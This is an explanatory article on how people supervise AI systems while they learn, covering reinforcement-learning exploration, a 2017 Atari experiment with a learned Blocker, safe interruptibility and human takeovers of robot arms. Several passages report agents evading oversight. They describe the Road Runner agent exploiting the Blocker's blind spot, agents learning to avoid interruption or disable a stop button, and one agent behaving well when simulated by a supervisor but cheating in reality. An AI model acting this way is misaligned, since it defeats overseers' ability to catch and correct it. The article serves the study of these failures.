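# Human supervision of AI systems while they learn: methods, costs and limits

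## What it means to supervise a system that is still learning

Human supervision of a learning AI system means that people watch, question, correct or stop the system while its behaviour is still changing. The system may be a program that plays video games, a robot, a car on a test road, software that runs a laboratory, or a large language model in training. The supervisor may approve each action, hold a stop button, answer occasional questions, or decide whether training continues.

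Most writing on human oversight of AI is about finished products. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) notes that the term usually refers to staff who oversee a system at run time, when it is already in use. A system that is still learning is harder to oversee because it has no normal behaviour yet for the overseer to get used to, and because it learns from some of its mistakes.

### Learning by trial and error

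A learning agent is a system that chooses actions and changes its behaviour according to their results. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains such an agent by trial and error, making actions that earn reward more likely. Suppose a small wheeled robot has to cross a tiled garden with a pond to reach its charger. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of miniature test worlds for learning agents, contains nearly the same puzzle in simulation, where the agent must reach a goal without touching water. The state is the tile on which the robot stands. The actions are the four moves to a neighbouring tile. The reward is a number that the robot's program receives after each move, say +50 for reaching the charger, −100 for entering the pond and −1 for an ordinary move, which favours short routes. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, and training looks for the policy that earns the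 highest total reward over the whole trip.

One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate of the total future reward for every action in every state. After each move the program corrects the estimate it has just used:

new estimate = old estimate + η × (reward + γ × best estimate at the next tile − old estimate)

The learning rate η sets how far one result shifts the estimate, and the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. Kevin Murphy's overview, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), derives rules of this form.

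Suppose every estimate starts at zero and η is 0.5. On a tile beside the pond, the robot tries a dry move and receives a penalty of 1, so the estimate for that move drops to −0.5. The same happens with the other two dry moves. The robot has never tried moving into the pond, so the estimate for that move is still zero, the highest of the four. A robot that always takes the action with the highest estimate will therefore drive into the water by its fourth visit to that tile. This holds early in training, before the charger's reward has affected the estimates for nearby tiles. The estimate for the pond move falls to −50 only after the accident.

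In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person block dangerous moves in Atari games. They point out that, without prior knowledge, an agent that learns by trial and error will not avoid a catastrophic action until it has tried that action, or a similar one, and learned from the bad result. They call an action catastrophic if the overseer finds it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. A car may drive too slowly while it learns, for example, but it may not hit a pedestrian. Trial and error alone cannot rule out the first catastrophe, which later learning may be unable to repair.

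### Exploration, and why people cannot always avoid it

Better starting estimates would solve only part of the problem. If the designers set the starting estimate for the pond to −100, the robot would stay dry, but it would still have to leave the routes it already knows to find the charger. This is exploration, which means trying actions whose results the agent does not yet know. It competes with exploitation, the use of what the agent has already learned.

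The simplest exploration method is the ε-greedy rule. With probability ε the agent picks an action at random, and otherwise it takes the one with the highest estimated value. If ε is 0.1 and there are four possible moves, each move has at least a 2.5 per cent chance of being chosen on every turn. This includes the move into the pond, however low its estimated value has fallen. Over forty turns beside the water, the agent has a 64 per cent chance of entering it at least once. *AI Safety Gridworlds* raises the same objection, that random exploration does not guarantee safety.

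More sophisticated exploration is not necessarily safer. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) warn in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that an agent following a coherent bad plan over a long stretch may do more harm than one that makes random mistakes. They add that the worst result in an Atari game is a lost life or some lost points, but that elsewhere a bad action may destroy the agent or trap it in a state it cannot leave. Learning also takes many trials. Goecks (2020) reports in the dissertation *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems* that RL with large neural networks still needs thousands or millions of samples to settle on a satisfactory policy.

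Engineers can reduce the number of dangerous trials without a person standing by, but the dangerous trials that remain are still a reason to have someone watch. Engineers can write the forbidden actions into the program by hand. Amodei, Olah and colleagues say this works well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance, which is true of one pond but not of a city street. Engineers can also train the agent in simulation, but Saunders and colleagues object that nobody can yet simulate people accurately enough for many tasks, and that safety matters most in tasks involving people. Their objection dates from 2017, but the hardest part, simulating how people change their strategy in response to a machine, has not obviously been solved. Finally, engineers can start the agent off with human demonstrations. The robot then begins with a sensible route, but any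 departure from it can be unsafe, and further training by reward can bring dangerous behaviour back.

### Choosing what to find out

Random exploration is wasteful as well as risky, and a learner can often do better by choosing the information that would help it most. Active learning is the study of learners that choose their own data. Usually the learner picks an example that it classifies with low confidence and sends a query, a request for a human judgement. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) gives a toy example with 400 points in two classes. A program trained on 30 labelled points drawn at random classified the remaining points with an accuracy of 0.7. With 30 points that it chose itself, close to the line where it was least certain, it reached 0.9. Such gains matter because labelling can be slow. Marking up the individual sounds in a speech recording can take 400 times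 as long as the recording lasts.

In *Active Learning with Statistical Models*, Cohn, Ghahramani and Jordan describe learners that choose their own data by taking actions, making queries or doing experiments. They expect this to help most where data are expensive or where the environment is complex or dangerous. A learner that chooses well needs fewer trials, so it has fewer chances to cause harm. But if it seeks out whatever it knows least about, it will be drawn to situations where nobody has yet checked its behaviour.

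How a person can supervise a learning system depends on what the system is doing at the time. When a robot drives across a garden, it is acting in the world, and its supervisor has to keep up with it. When it stops at the edge of some wet stones and proposes to put one wheel on them to measure the grip, it is running a deliberate experiment. The experiment has a beginning and an end, and someone can read the proposal before the robot moves. Laboratory experiments leave even more time for human review, because a few minutes add little to work that is already slow and expensive. Cohn and colleagues note that in industrial settings a single data point may take days to gather and cost thousands of dollars.

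The robot may also use model-based RL, in which the agent first learns a model of its surroundings that predicts the next state and the reward for each action, and then tries out routes inside the model. An overseer can inspect a planned route before the robot moves. Saunders and colleagues thought that such agents might learn which actions are catastrophic without ever trying them, much as chemists avoid certain substances to which no human has ever been exposed. This depends on the model being right about places the agent has not visited, and a model learned entirely from dry tiles may be quite wrong about water. Planning inside the model also reduces the need for real actions without eliminating it. As *Reinforcement Learning* explains, practitioners often alternate between improving the model and planning with it, and use the half-trained policy to decide what data to collect next.

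### Two meanings of "supervised"

The word "supervised" is confusing here because machine learning researchers have long used it to mean something else. Supervised learning means learning from examples that people have labelled. For instance, a program might learn to tell ponds from lawns using a thousand photographs marked "pond" or "lawn". The people who label the photographs don't supervise the program in the everyday sense, and they may have finished their work months before training begins.

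*Using reinforcement learning to learn how to play text-based games* (2018) states that an RL agent "does not have any supervisor", meaning that nobody gives the agent correct answers. Somebody may still be watching it. The garden robot, for example, learns without labels, but its owner may be beside it all day. One system can also involve both kinds of supervision. In the Atari experiment, a program trained by supervised learning copied the decisions of the person who had been supervising. An overseer is a person who watches a learning agent and may act on what they see, or a model that stands in for that person. An intervention is an overseer's act of blocking, replacing or stopping what the agent does.

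### In, on and out of the loop

Human supervision varies in how closely a person controls what the system does. With a human in the loop, each action needs approval, so a robot that proposes turning left waits until its owner presses a key. With a human on the loop, the robot drives by itself while its owner watches and can press a stop button. With no human in the loop, the robot drives unsupervised.

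In *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), Baum and Laux argue that being in the loop and being on the loop differ in kind, not degree. The process produces no output without the person in the loop. A person on the loop stands outside the normal chain of events and can prevent, change or override the output. Baum and Laux claim that genuine oversight belongs to the person on the loop, even though approving everything looks stricter, because approval can become a formality. An owner who has pressed a key to approve a robot's actions nine hundred times without incident may press it again without looking, and the robot then has a human in the loop but no oversight. For Baum and Laux, an overseer must be prepared and in a position to monitor consciously and to step in. This requires attention, which a person's place in the process cannot guarantee.

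*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls control from within the loop the strongest and slowest kind, and says it tends to become rubber-stamping when the volume is high. It describes control from on the loop as efficient but dependent on vigilance, which fades, and adds that a monitor on the loop needs some signal that distinguishes bad actions from merely unusual ones. Such a signal is hard to find even for a finished product. It is weakest early in training, when the danger is greatest, because nearly everything the agent does then is unusual.

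Organisations tend to move people from in the loop to on the loop as they gain confidence in a system. Almost all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed that a human in the loop is the current default, and many expected a shift to on the loop. One, from the energy industry, spoke of being able to "incrementally release the human" once the system had earned trust. This is sensible for a learning agent, but the agent can still encounter a hazard, such as a pond, for the first time after months of operation.

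Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* describes a system that consults a person on a tiny random share of its decisions, for instance 0.001 per cent, and otherwise does what it predicts the person would have said. One person could then oversee many machines and take hours over each answer. The safety of the other decisions depends on the system's predictions.

### Four measures and a formula

One measure for comparing such arrangements is coverage, the share of the agent's activity that an overseer or monitor examines. A human in the loop is supposed to examine everything, so coverage is nominally 100 per cent, while a human on the loop examines as much as they can manage.

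Response time is the time between a dangerous act and the intervention that stops it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides the overseer's work into monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening, each of which takes time. If the robot covers one tile a second and its owner needs two seconds for all four, the stop button helps only when the owner can see the trouble at least three moves ahead. An owner in the loop avoids this problem because the robot waits. But Saunders and colleagues note that some tasks are too fast for anyone to step in, and that slowing down a task, where that is possible, may make learning too slow.

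Human time spent is the number of working hours that supervision takes. Dangerous acts missed are those the overseer fails to catch, either because nobody was looking or because someone looked and misjudged the act.

A simple formula gives the human time:

human time = number of decisions × share reviewed × seconds per review

The time a person spends supervising a system while it learns is the number of actions the system takes, multiplied by the share the person reviews and the time each review takes. This extends the formula that Saunders and colleagues used, in which a person labels every observation and the share is therefore 1. Suppose a robot makes 100,000 moves while it learns, and its owner needs 0.8 seconds to review each one, the average in their experiment with the game Pong. Reviewing every move takes 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours. Reviewing 5 per cent of them takes about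 67 minutes.

Reviewing fewer moves saves time, but the formula doesn't account for danger. Suppose 40 of the 100,000 moves head for the pond. An owner who reviews 5 per cent of the moves at random will see, on average, two of those 40, and the other 38 will go ahead. To keep the robot out of the pond with only 67 minutes of review, someone or something has to know beforehand which 5,000 moves to check.

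## A person who blocks dangerous moves: the Atari experiment of 2017

In an experiment by Saunders and colleagues, a person watched an agent play an Atari video game for the first four and a half hours of its training and blocked every catastrophic move. A program then learned from the person's decisions which moves to block, and took over for the rest of the training. Losing at Atari harms nobody, so the researchers could let catastrophes happen and count them, along with the hours of human work.

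### Action pruning

Two of the four researchers had already helped to design a simpler version. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes action pruning, in which a person removes a dangerous action from the agent's options when the agent first tries it. In the paper's example, an agent moves around a grid with lava pits, earning 1 point for reaching the goal and losing 200 for falling into a pit. When the agent tries to step into a pit, the person blocks the move. The agent stays on its square but receives a penalty of at least 200 points, as if it had fallen. Software records the square and the forbidden move in a table. Once the agent has tried every deadly move, the software can use the table to block them all, and the person can leave. The method works with any learning algorithm because it only changes the actions the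 agent sends out and the states and rewards it receives.

The person does not need perfect knowledge of the task. Abel and colleagues prove that if the person's estimate of an action's long-term value is never wrong by more than β, they can block every action whose estimate is more than 2β below the highest one and never block the best action. At worst, the person rates the best action β too low and another action β too high, so the best action can look at most 2β worse than the other. By similar reasoning, any action left unblocked is at most 4β worse than the best. If β is 5 points, the person blocks every action that looks more than 10 points worse than the highest-rated one, and each remaining action is at most 20 points worse than the best. The proof covers one action at a time, so an agent that makes such a mistake at every step can lose far more.

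Abel and colleagues tested the protocol on Catcher, a simplified form of the bat-and-ball game Pong, and counted moving the paddle faster than a set limit as the catastrophe. They used a short program in place of the person because real human oversight would have been too much work and slowed training. After 400,000 actions, an agent without blocking was performing nearly as well as the blocked agent, but its total return over the whole period was about five times worse.

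A table works only if the agent keeps meeting the same situations. A video game can produce more screens than anyone could list, so for such cases Abel and colleagues proposed a classifier, a program trained by supervised learning to sort new situations into "catastrophic" and "not catastrophic". Saunders and colleagues built one and had real people label its training examples.

### Three phases of training

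In the first phase, an untrained agent starts to play, with the game slowed down so that a person can keep up. At each frame, the overseer sees the screen and the agent's proposed action. The overseer lets acceptable actions through but replaces a catastrophic action with a safe one, and the agent then receives a penalty in place of the usual reward. Saunders and Sastry were the overseers. Their software stored every screen and proposed action, with a label showing whether the overseer had blocked the action.

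In the second phase the researchers paused the game and trained a neural network, called the Blocker, on these labels. For each new screen and action, the Blocker outputs a number between 0 and 1, and it blocks the action if the number exceeds a threshold. Missing a catastrophe is much worse than blocking a harmless move, so the method starts with a very low threshold, which blocks too many harmless moves, and raises it until the agent can learn the game.

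In the third phase, the Blocker replaced the person and the game ran at normal speed for 12 to 24 hours. The Blocker stays in place permanently because the agent may keep exploring at random or forget what it has learned.

The Blocker also needed a replacement for each blocked action. In Pong the replacement was always "up". In Space Invaders, where the player shoots at descending aliens from behind barriers, it was the agent's own action without the shot. In Road Runner, a chase game based on the cartoon, the agent received a penalty and had to choose again. The Blocker never blocked the action it rated least dangerous, so that the agent always had a move.

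### The catastrophes and the results

In each game the researchers defined one outcome as a catastrophe. In Pong it was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, which is harmless in the ordinary game. In Space Invaders it was shooting one's own barriers, and in Road Runner it was losing a life on the first level, usually by touching the Coyote.

Saunders and colleagues call all three catastrophes locally avoidable, meaning that a different action just before the event prevents it. The overseers therefore only had to notice that a catastrophe was imminent, not play well. Losing a point in Pong may not be locally avoidable, because the decisive mistake can come hundreds of frames earlier. Many real tasks are also harder in this respect. Abel and colleagues give the example of a car with so much momentum that braking at the last second cannot save it.

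Saunders and colleagues compared blocking with no oversight and with penalizing each catastrophe without blocking. Their charts show these rough totals over about 16 million frames of Pong, 7 million of Space Invaders and 30 million of Road Runner.

| Game | No oversight | Penalty only | Blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | hundreds of thousands | dozens | none |
| Space Invaders | hundreds of thousands | more than 100,000 | none |
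| Road Runner | tens of thousands | about 10,000 | about 1 per 10,000 frames |

In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents learned to play well without a single catastrophe. In Road Runner, blocking cut deaths per frame fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001, which still leaves about 100 deaths in every million frames.

The Pong Blocker also worked on agents it had never overseen. Saunders and colleagues tried it with different network designs, a different learning algorithm, and an agent they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. It stopped every catastrophe, and all the agents still mastered the game. One session of labelling can therefore protect several experiments, at least when the catastrophe is this simple.

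### How the Road Runner agent got past the Blocker

Agents that learn Road Runner by trial and error often discover that they can raise their score by dying. An agent that dies at exactly the right moment repeats part of the first level, where it scores more than on the unfamiliar second level. The Blocker should have made this impossible by preventing every death on the first level.

The first full attempt worked for 16 million frames, but then the death rate rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. Videos showed that the agent was dying in a new way. It moved along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote. This part of the screen looks different from the rest, which is presumably why the Blocker misclassified the agent's moves there.

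The agent did not need to know about the Blocker to do this. Random exploration leads to unusual situations, and the Blocker will misjudge some of them. If it wrongly allows an action that earns points, training makes that action more likely, so the agent learns to exploit the Blocker's mistakes. In Pong the agent gained nothing from entering the forbidden zone, which may be one reason the Blocker kept working in that game.

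Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in their own labels for the 20,000 frames used to train the Blocker, and trained it again. The death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, so human error had caused part of the failure. But the researchers discovered the mistakes only because the agent had already died many times, which would have been too late in a task with real catastrophes. They suggest bringing the person back for further sessions as the agent's behaviour changes, which would take more of that person's time.

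### Why a penalty was not enough

A large penalty for catastrophes did not seem to make blocking unnecessary, even after the first few accidents. The agents learned to avoid most catastrophes, but in all three games the rate seemed to level off above zero. In Pong and Road Runner, Saunders and colleagues set the penalty higher than the best score an agent could achieve, so causing a catastrophe could never be worthwhile. In Space Invaders, their algorithm reduced all rewards to +1 or −1, which made the penalty too weak for a fair test.

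The cause in Pong was catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose old knowledge while it learns new things. Once the agent avoids the bottom of the screen, it stops collecting examples of what happens there. Training keeps changing the network as the agent learns other things, until the network rates the forbidden move as acceptable again. The agent then has to cause another catastrophe before it relearns to avoid that move.

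Saunders and colleagues checked this explanation by counting how often the blocked agent still attempted a catastrophe after it had mastered Pong. The normal rate was 0.012 attempts per game. They first removed the randomness from the agent's choices, to test whether the attempts were just exploration, but the rate rose to 0.079. When they stopped the learning and left the randomness in place, the rate fell to 0.003. It was zero with both switched off. During normal training, the probability of choosing the forbidden move swung between one in a billion and 0.3. An agent can therefore go a long time without an accident and still be unsafe to leave alone. The Blocker doesn't have this problem, because its training has stopped.

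### The cost of rare catastrophes

The Blocker can only learn to recognise catastrophes if its training data contain enough of them. If they are rare, the person has to sit through a great many harmless frames to collect each example. Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time as follows:

human time = seconds per frame × frames per attempted catastrophe × examples needed

In Pong, the overseer needed 0.8 seconds per frame, the agent attempted a catastrophe once every 166 frames, and the Blocker learned from 120 examples. Multiplying these gives about 15,900 seconds, or 4.4 hours, of the overseer's time.

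The agent produced examples this often only because it was still a beginner. After 200,000 frames it had learned to avoid the forbidden zone and attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 frames. If the researchers had started with an agent at that stage, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days of continuous labelling. Training a Blocker therefore takes more human time when the agent is safer, although the agent still needs one.

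Suppose a more complicated danger requires 1,000 examples, again at 0.8 seconds per frame. If one frame in 1,000 is catastrophic, the person has to label a million frames, which takes about 222 hours, or between five and six working weeks. If one frame in a million is catastrophic, the person has to label a billion frames, which takes about 25 years without a break. Even at 0.1 seconds per frame, the minimum Saunders and colleagues assume a person needs, the job would take more than three years.

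The researchers estimated how long a person would need to oversee an agent learning Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with many rooms, supposing that walking off a ledge were a catastrophe. An agent of that period might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge. They estimated that overseeing it would take a person at least a year. At the speed of the Pong overseer, it would take two and a half years.

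The Blocker still requires far less human work than constant oversight. In a summary published in 2018, Saunders and colleagues report that labelling about 40,000 frames of Space Invaders took 4 hours, and that the agent needed 5 million frames to reach its final standard. They estimate that watching all of these would take 125 hours, but their figures give 125 sessions of 4 hours, or 500 hours. The Blocker thus replaced more than 99 per cent of the human work.

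Researchers can also make catastrophes more common in the training data. In Space Invaders the agent starts on the left. After the overseer blocked it from shooting the left-hand barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier and never went near the other two. Saunders and colleagues estimated that the overseer would need 70 hours of labelling to see enough shots at all three. Instead, they started some games with the agent in the centre or on the right, and finished in about 4 hours. This only works if someone knows where the dangers are and can safely put the agent near them.

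### Does being blocked distort learning?

When an overseer blocks an agent's actions, this changes the environment the agent learns in. Saunders and colleagues saw no harm from this. Their blocked agents improved faster and scored much better than agents that only received penalties. But an agent with a good score may still have learned to avoid its overseer as well as to do the task.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates the danger with a warehouse robot. The robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. The person only wants to keep the robot dry, but the shutdowns lower the average reward for a job outside to 0.5, which gives the robot a reason to stay indoors. In the same way, an agent that loses reward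 whenever someone presses its stop button may learn to disable the button.

Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if repeated interruptions don't stop it from learning to act as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. They treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy by another one, such as stopping or stepping back from a cliff. In state s, the probability that the agent takes action a is then:

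θ × I(s) × (probability of a under the interruption policy) + (1 − θ × I(s)) × (probability of a under the agent's own policy)

I(s) is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how strongly the situation calls for an interruption. The factor θ keeps the actual probability of interruption lower at first, so that the agent can explore, and rises towards 1 over time. The agent passes the test if its own policy approaches the best possible policy for a world without interruptions.

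Q-learning, the method that the garden robot used, passes under certain conditions. A closely related method called Sarsa does not. They differ only in the target towards which they correct an estimate:

Q-learning target = reward + γ × estimate for the best next action

Sarsa target = reward + γ × estimate for the next action actually taken

If the overseer forces the agent to take a poor next action, the Sarsa target falls. The Q-learning target does not, because it uses the best action available, whether or not the overseer allowed it. A Sarsa agent therefore learns to avoid places where interruptions happen, unlike a Q-learning agent.

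Orseau and Armstrong prove the point with a world of two states. One option gives a reward of 0.9 at every step and never leads to an interruption. The other gives 1 at every step but passes through a state where an interruption forces the agent to take an action that gives no reward. With a discount factor of 0.5, the first option is worth 1.8 in total and the second 2. If the chance of interruption is at least one half, the second option is worth at most 1.75, so a Sarsa agent can learn to choose the first. To fix this, when someone interrupts the agent, the program calculates the Sarsa target with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the overseer imposed.

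This result is difficult to apply to the Atari experiment. The proof for Q-learning requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, so an overseer can't block any action with certainty while the agent is learning. But an overseer who wants no catastrophes has to block catastrophic actions with certainty. Orseau and Armstrong also leave open whether methods that adjust the policy directly can be safely interruptible, and the agents that played Pong and Road Runner used such a method. Finally, Saunders and colleagues added a penalty because they wanted their agents to learn from being blocked.

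Orseau and Armstrong had attributed the different responses to interruption to the fact that Q-learning can learn about one policy while following another, whereas Sarsa learns about the policy it follows. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) corrected part of this explanation by showing that a version of Sarsa can ignore interruptions while still learning about its own policy. Whether an algorithm ignores them depends on which next action it uses in its calculation.

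They also tested what agents do when a supervisor checks them in simulation first. The agent could do a task in a simulation or in reality, and in either place it could do the task properly or exploit a flaw in the reward for one extra point. The real task gave more reward. If the agent chose reality, the supervisor first simulated its policy and aborted the real task if the agent cheated in the simulation. Q-learning produced an agent that tried to cheat in both places, and the supervisor caught it. Ordinary Sarsa produced an agent that chose the simulation, where no one would intervene, and cheated there. An evolution strategy, which tries out whole policies and favours those with the highest total reward, produced an agent that behaved properly in the simulation, so the supervisor let it through, and it cheated in reality. Each method gave the same result in all 100 of its training runs.

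Langlois and Everitt prefer the Q-learning agent, although it earned less, because its cheating is obvious to the supervisor. They suggest that understanding how agents respond to blocking could help avoid failures like the one in Road Runner. This may be true of agents that learn to work around an overseer, but it would not have fixed the Blocker. The deaths that the Blocker missed earned real points, so even an agent that ignored blocking could have learned to repeat them. Ignoring interference also has a drawback. In another of their tests, the Q-learning agent left its off switch alone but drank whisky that made its later moves erratic, because it ignored that interference too.

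### Later work on the labelling cost

Saunders and colleagues proposed four ways to reduce the time a person spent supervising. The Blocker could learn from fewer examples, the agent could look for catastrophes early on, the person could rest while the agent was in safe and familiar territory, or the agent could be model-based.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Look Before You Leap*, tried this with simulated robots. A person labels dangerous states, but the Blocker can also learn from existing logs or explicit safety rules, which could reduce the labelling. They gave the agent extra reward for visiting places where its model was uncertain, and reduced this bonus near anything the Blocker rated as dangerous. They trained four Blockers instead of one, so that disagreement between them would reveal uncertain cases. Before each action, the program predicts several steps ahead with a learned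 model, and the Blockers rate the predicted states. If any of these looks too dangerous, a planning program chooses another action. The method can therefore avoid catastrophes that nobody can prevent at the last moment, provided the model's predictions are right. To counter forgetting, they stored safe and unsafe experiences separately. In their five simulated tasks, the method led to fewer catastrophes than the alternatives, including the 2017 scheme.

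*SafeDojo* (2026) takes the use of models further by moving much of the trial and error into a learned video model of the world. It trains policies for robots that follow instructions. On the first level of a safety benchmark, the share of tasks completed safely was 8.25 percentage points higher than with the best competing method. On a second level, which the robots had not trained for, it did only about as well as the best competitor that used no world model.

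Another approach replaces the human labels with the judgement of an existing AI model. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a description such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". These scores adjusted the rewards during training but did not block any actions, so the method is closer to the penalty-only comparison than to the Blocker. In a driving simulator with heavy traffic and a large map, the share of trips with a catastrophic safety cost fell from 31.6 to 19.4 per cent, though some of this improvement may have come from cars that barely moved. In the easiest setting, the share rose from 14.0 to 32.7 per cent.

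Tetteh and Fleming then used a separate racing simulator to check whether the scores rose before collisions. They found no rise in the 40 steps before each one. An overseer who blocks dangerous moves has to see a collision coming, so these scores could not have replaced the person in the Atari experiment.

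## A person who takes over the controls: robots that learn on real hardware

The overseers of the Atari agent could only veto a move, but a person supervising a robot arm can also take the controls and show the arm what to do instead. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a training system built around such takeovers. Arms trained with it learned to push a memory card into a computer motherboard, fit a timing belt over its pulleys and assemble an IKEA shelf, practising on the real objects. Despite "human-in-the-loop" in the title, the operator is on the loop, because the arm moves by itself until the operator steps in.

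### How a correction becomes training data

Before training starts, the operator steers the arm by remote control for about five minutes to collect roughly 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure. A classifier trained on these supplies the reward, which is positive when the task is complete and zero otherwise. The operator then records 20 to 30 full demonstrations, which go into the demo buffer. A second store, the RL buffer, records what happens during training.

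The operator watches the arm practise, with one hand on a SpaceMouse, a knob that moves in three dimensions. If the arm is heading for a state it cannot recover from, or keeps repeating a poor move, the operator takes control by pushing the knob. The software saves the corrected steps in both buffers, and the arm's own steps, before and after the takeover, only in the RL buffer.

Each policy update draws half its examples from each buffer, which gives corrections extra weight. Suppose the demo buffer holds 2,000 steps, the RL buffer holds 20,000, and an update draws 100 from each. One of the arm's own steps then has a 0.5 per cent chance of being drawn. A corrected step is in both buffers, so it has a 5 per cent chance through the demo buffer and another 0.5 per cent through the RL buffer. The program therefore learns from it about eleven times as often.

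The learning rule is related to Q-learning. Like Orseau and Armstrong's repaired version of Sarsa, it leaves out the operator's action when estimating the value of the step just before a takeover. However, Luo and colleagues warn against repeated long interventions that carry the task through to success, because the program then overestimates the value of the states involved and training becomes unstable. They found that the arm improved faster when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise left it to explore.

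Interventions should become rarer because each one shows the arm how to recover from a mistake, and the arm then learns from the reward which earlier steps lead to that recovery. In HIL-SERL, the intervention rate (the share of time steps under the operator's control) fell to zero, and the takeovers became shorter. But the operator decides when to step in, and Luo and colleagues deliberately intervened less as the arm improved, so a falling rate is weaker evidence of skill than a test of the finished policy.

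### Results and human time

Luo and colleagues trained policies for twelve separate skills and tested each finished policy this way 100 times, and every attempt succeeded. For comparison, they trained other policies by imitation, which copies the person's actions without using a reward. These policies had the same number of practice episodes and a similar number of corrections, except in the last two tasks below, where they copied 50 and 200 recorded demonstrations.

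| Task | HIL-SERL training (hours) | Imitation success (%) | Seconds per task, imitation | Seconds per task, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert memory card | 1.5 | 29 | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Pick up and insert USB plug | 2.5 | 26 | 13.4 | 6.7 |
| Press cable into clip | 1.25 | 95 | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| Fit car dashboard (two arms) | 2 | 41 | 20.3 | 8.8 |
| Fit timing belt (two arms) | 6 | 2 | 9.1 | 7.2 |
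| Whip a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 | 8 | not reported | not reported |
| Flip an object in a pan | 1 | 46 | 3.9 | 3.8 |

Imitation succeeded 49.7 per cent of the time across all the tasks. A policy that copies a person also copies the person's hesitations and detours, whereas a policy trained with a reward gets a higher reward for any quicker route the arm finds.

Luo and colleagues also tested how much the human help mattered by removing it. With neither demonstrations nor corrections, the arm failed every attempt at the three tasks they tried. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it succeeded in 48 per cent of attempts at the memory card task, none at the dashboard task and all at the pan task. Corrections mattered most where the arm has to react to contact, and made no difference to the quick flip in the pan.

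The twelve skills took just under 24 hours of training in total. An operator who must be ready to take over has to watch throughout, even after the intervention rate has reached zero, so each skill requires roughly as much human time as training time. This is manageable for a task that takes two hours to train, but Luo and colleagues are unsure whether the method extends to much longer tasks, and they did not test it in unstructured surroundings.

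The study provides less evidence about safety than about skill, because it measured success, speed and intervention rate but did not count dangerous acts during training. The best evidence of gentle handling is that the computer started up after the arm had assembled its parts. A hundred successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3 per cent, which is acceptable for fitting cable clips but too high for tasks that must never fail.

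### Who decides when control passes

The imitation policies in this comparison used the method in *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018). An earlier method, DAgger, asks an expert what to do in the states the learner visits, but does not give the expert full control. Kelly and colleagues argue that this can be unsafe, and that people give worse answers when the machine does not respond promptly to their actions. In HG-DAgger, which they tested on simulated and real driving, the expert decides when to take full control. HIL-SERL uses the same arrangement, known as human-gated control.

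Human-gated control requires someone to watch all the time. Under robot-gated control, the robot sends a query when it needs help, so the person can do other things. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) bases the query on two estimates. The first, novelty, is how unfamiliar a state is. The program estimates it by training several copies of the policy on different random samples of the human data and calculating how much their proposed actions vary. The second, risk, is 1 minus the estimated probability of reaching the goal from the current state, with later success counting for less. Risk can be high even in a familiar state, for example when the robot has to thread a ring over a peg with little room for error.

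The switching rule is:

robot to person, if novelty > δₕ or risk > βₕ

person to robot, if (squared difference between their actions) < δᵣ and risk < βᵣ

The person sets only a budget α, the share of time steps at which the robot may ask for help. If α is 0.01, the program sets δₕ and βₕ so that 1 per cent of the states visited so far exceed each threshold. It sets βᵣ at the median risk, well below βₕ, so that control does not switch back and forth. It sets δᵣ to the average difference between the robot's and the person's actions in states where the person was in control.

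These thresholds set how often the robot asks for help but do not limit the danger it may face. A robot working beside a cliff and one working on a carpet will send about the same number of queries if they have the same budget and stay in familiar territory. The budget is also approximate. In a simulated peg task with α at 0.01, novelty triggered switches at a rate of 1.15 per cent and risk at 0.79 per cent, which together is nearly twice the budget. The rule also does not guarantee a query before every disaster. Researchers have tried to prove such a guarantee for some theoretical schemes with a mentor.

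Robot-gated control worked well as a way of teaching. After training on the peg task, the policy succeeded without help in 73 of 100 attempts, against 57 for HG-DAgger. On a real surgical robot that routed a cable around pegs, it succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts and HG-DAgger in 10, too close to separate the methods. Hoque and colleagues also asked ten people to supervise three simulated robots each. The robots completed 9.2 tasks on average with ThriftyDAgger, compared with 5.1 under HG-DAgger, and the supervisors played a memory card game between queries. Each robot spent about 26 of its 350 steps waiting for help, a delay that is acceptable in the peg task but would not be in a moving car.

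Whether robot-gated control saves effort depends on the cost of an interruption. Hoque and colleagues define the burden on the supervisor as:

burden = number of switches × (steps lost per switch + human actions per intervention)

In the peg task, ThriftyDAgger averaged 0.88 interventions and 43.6 human actions per successful training episode, while HG-DAgger averaged 1.49 and 20.3. If the burden is counted as human actions plus a fixed number of steps for the switch at each intervention, ThriftyDAgger's is lighter only if that number is more than about 38. But this formula leaves out the time spent watching, which is the main burden of HG-DAgger.

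### A simulated driver that learns to need less help

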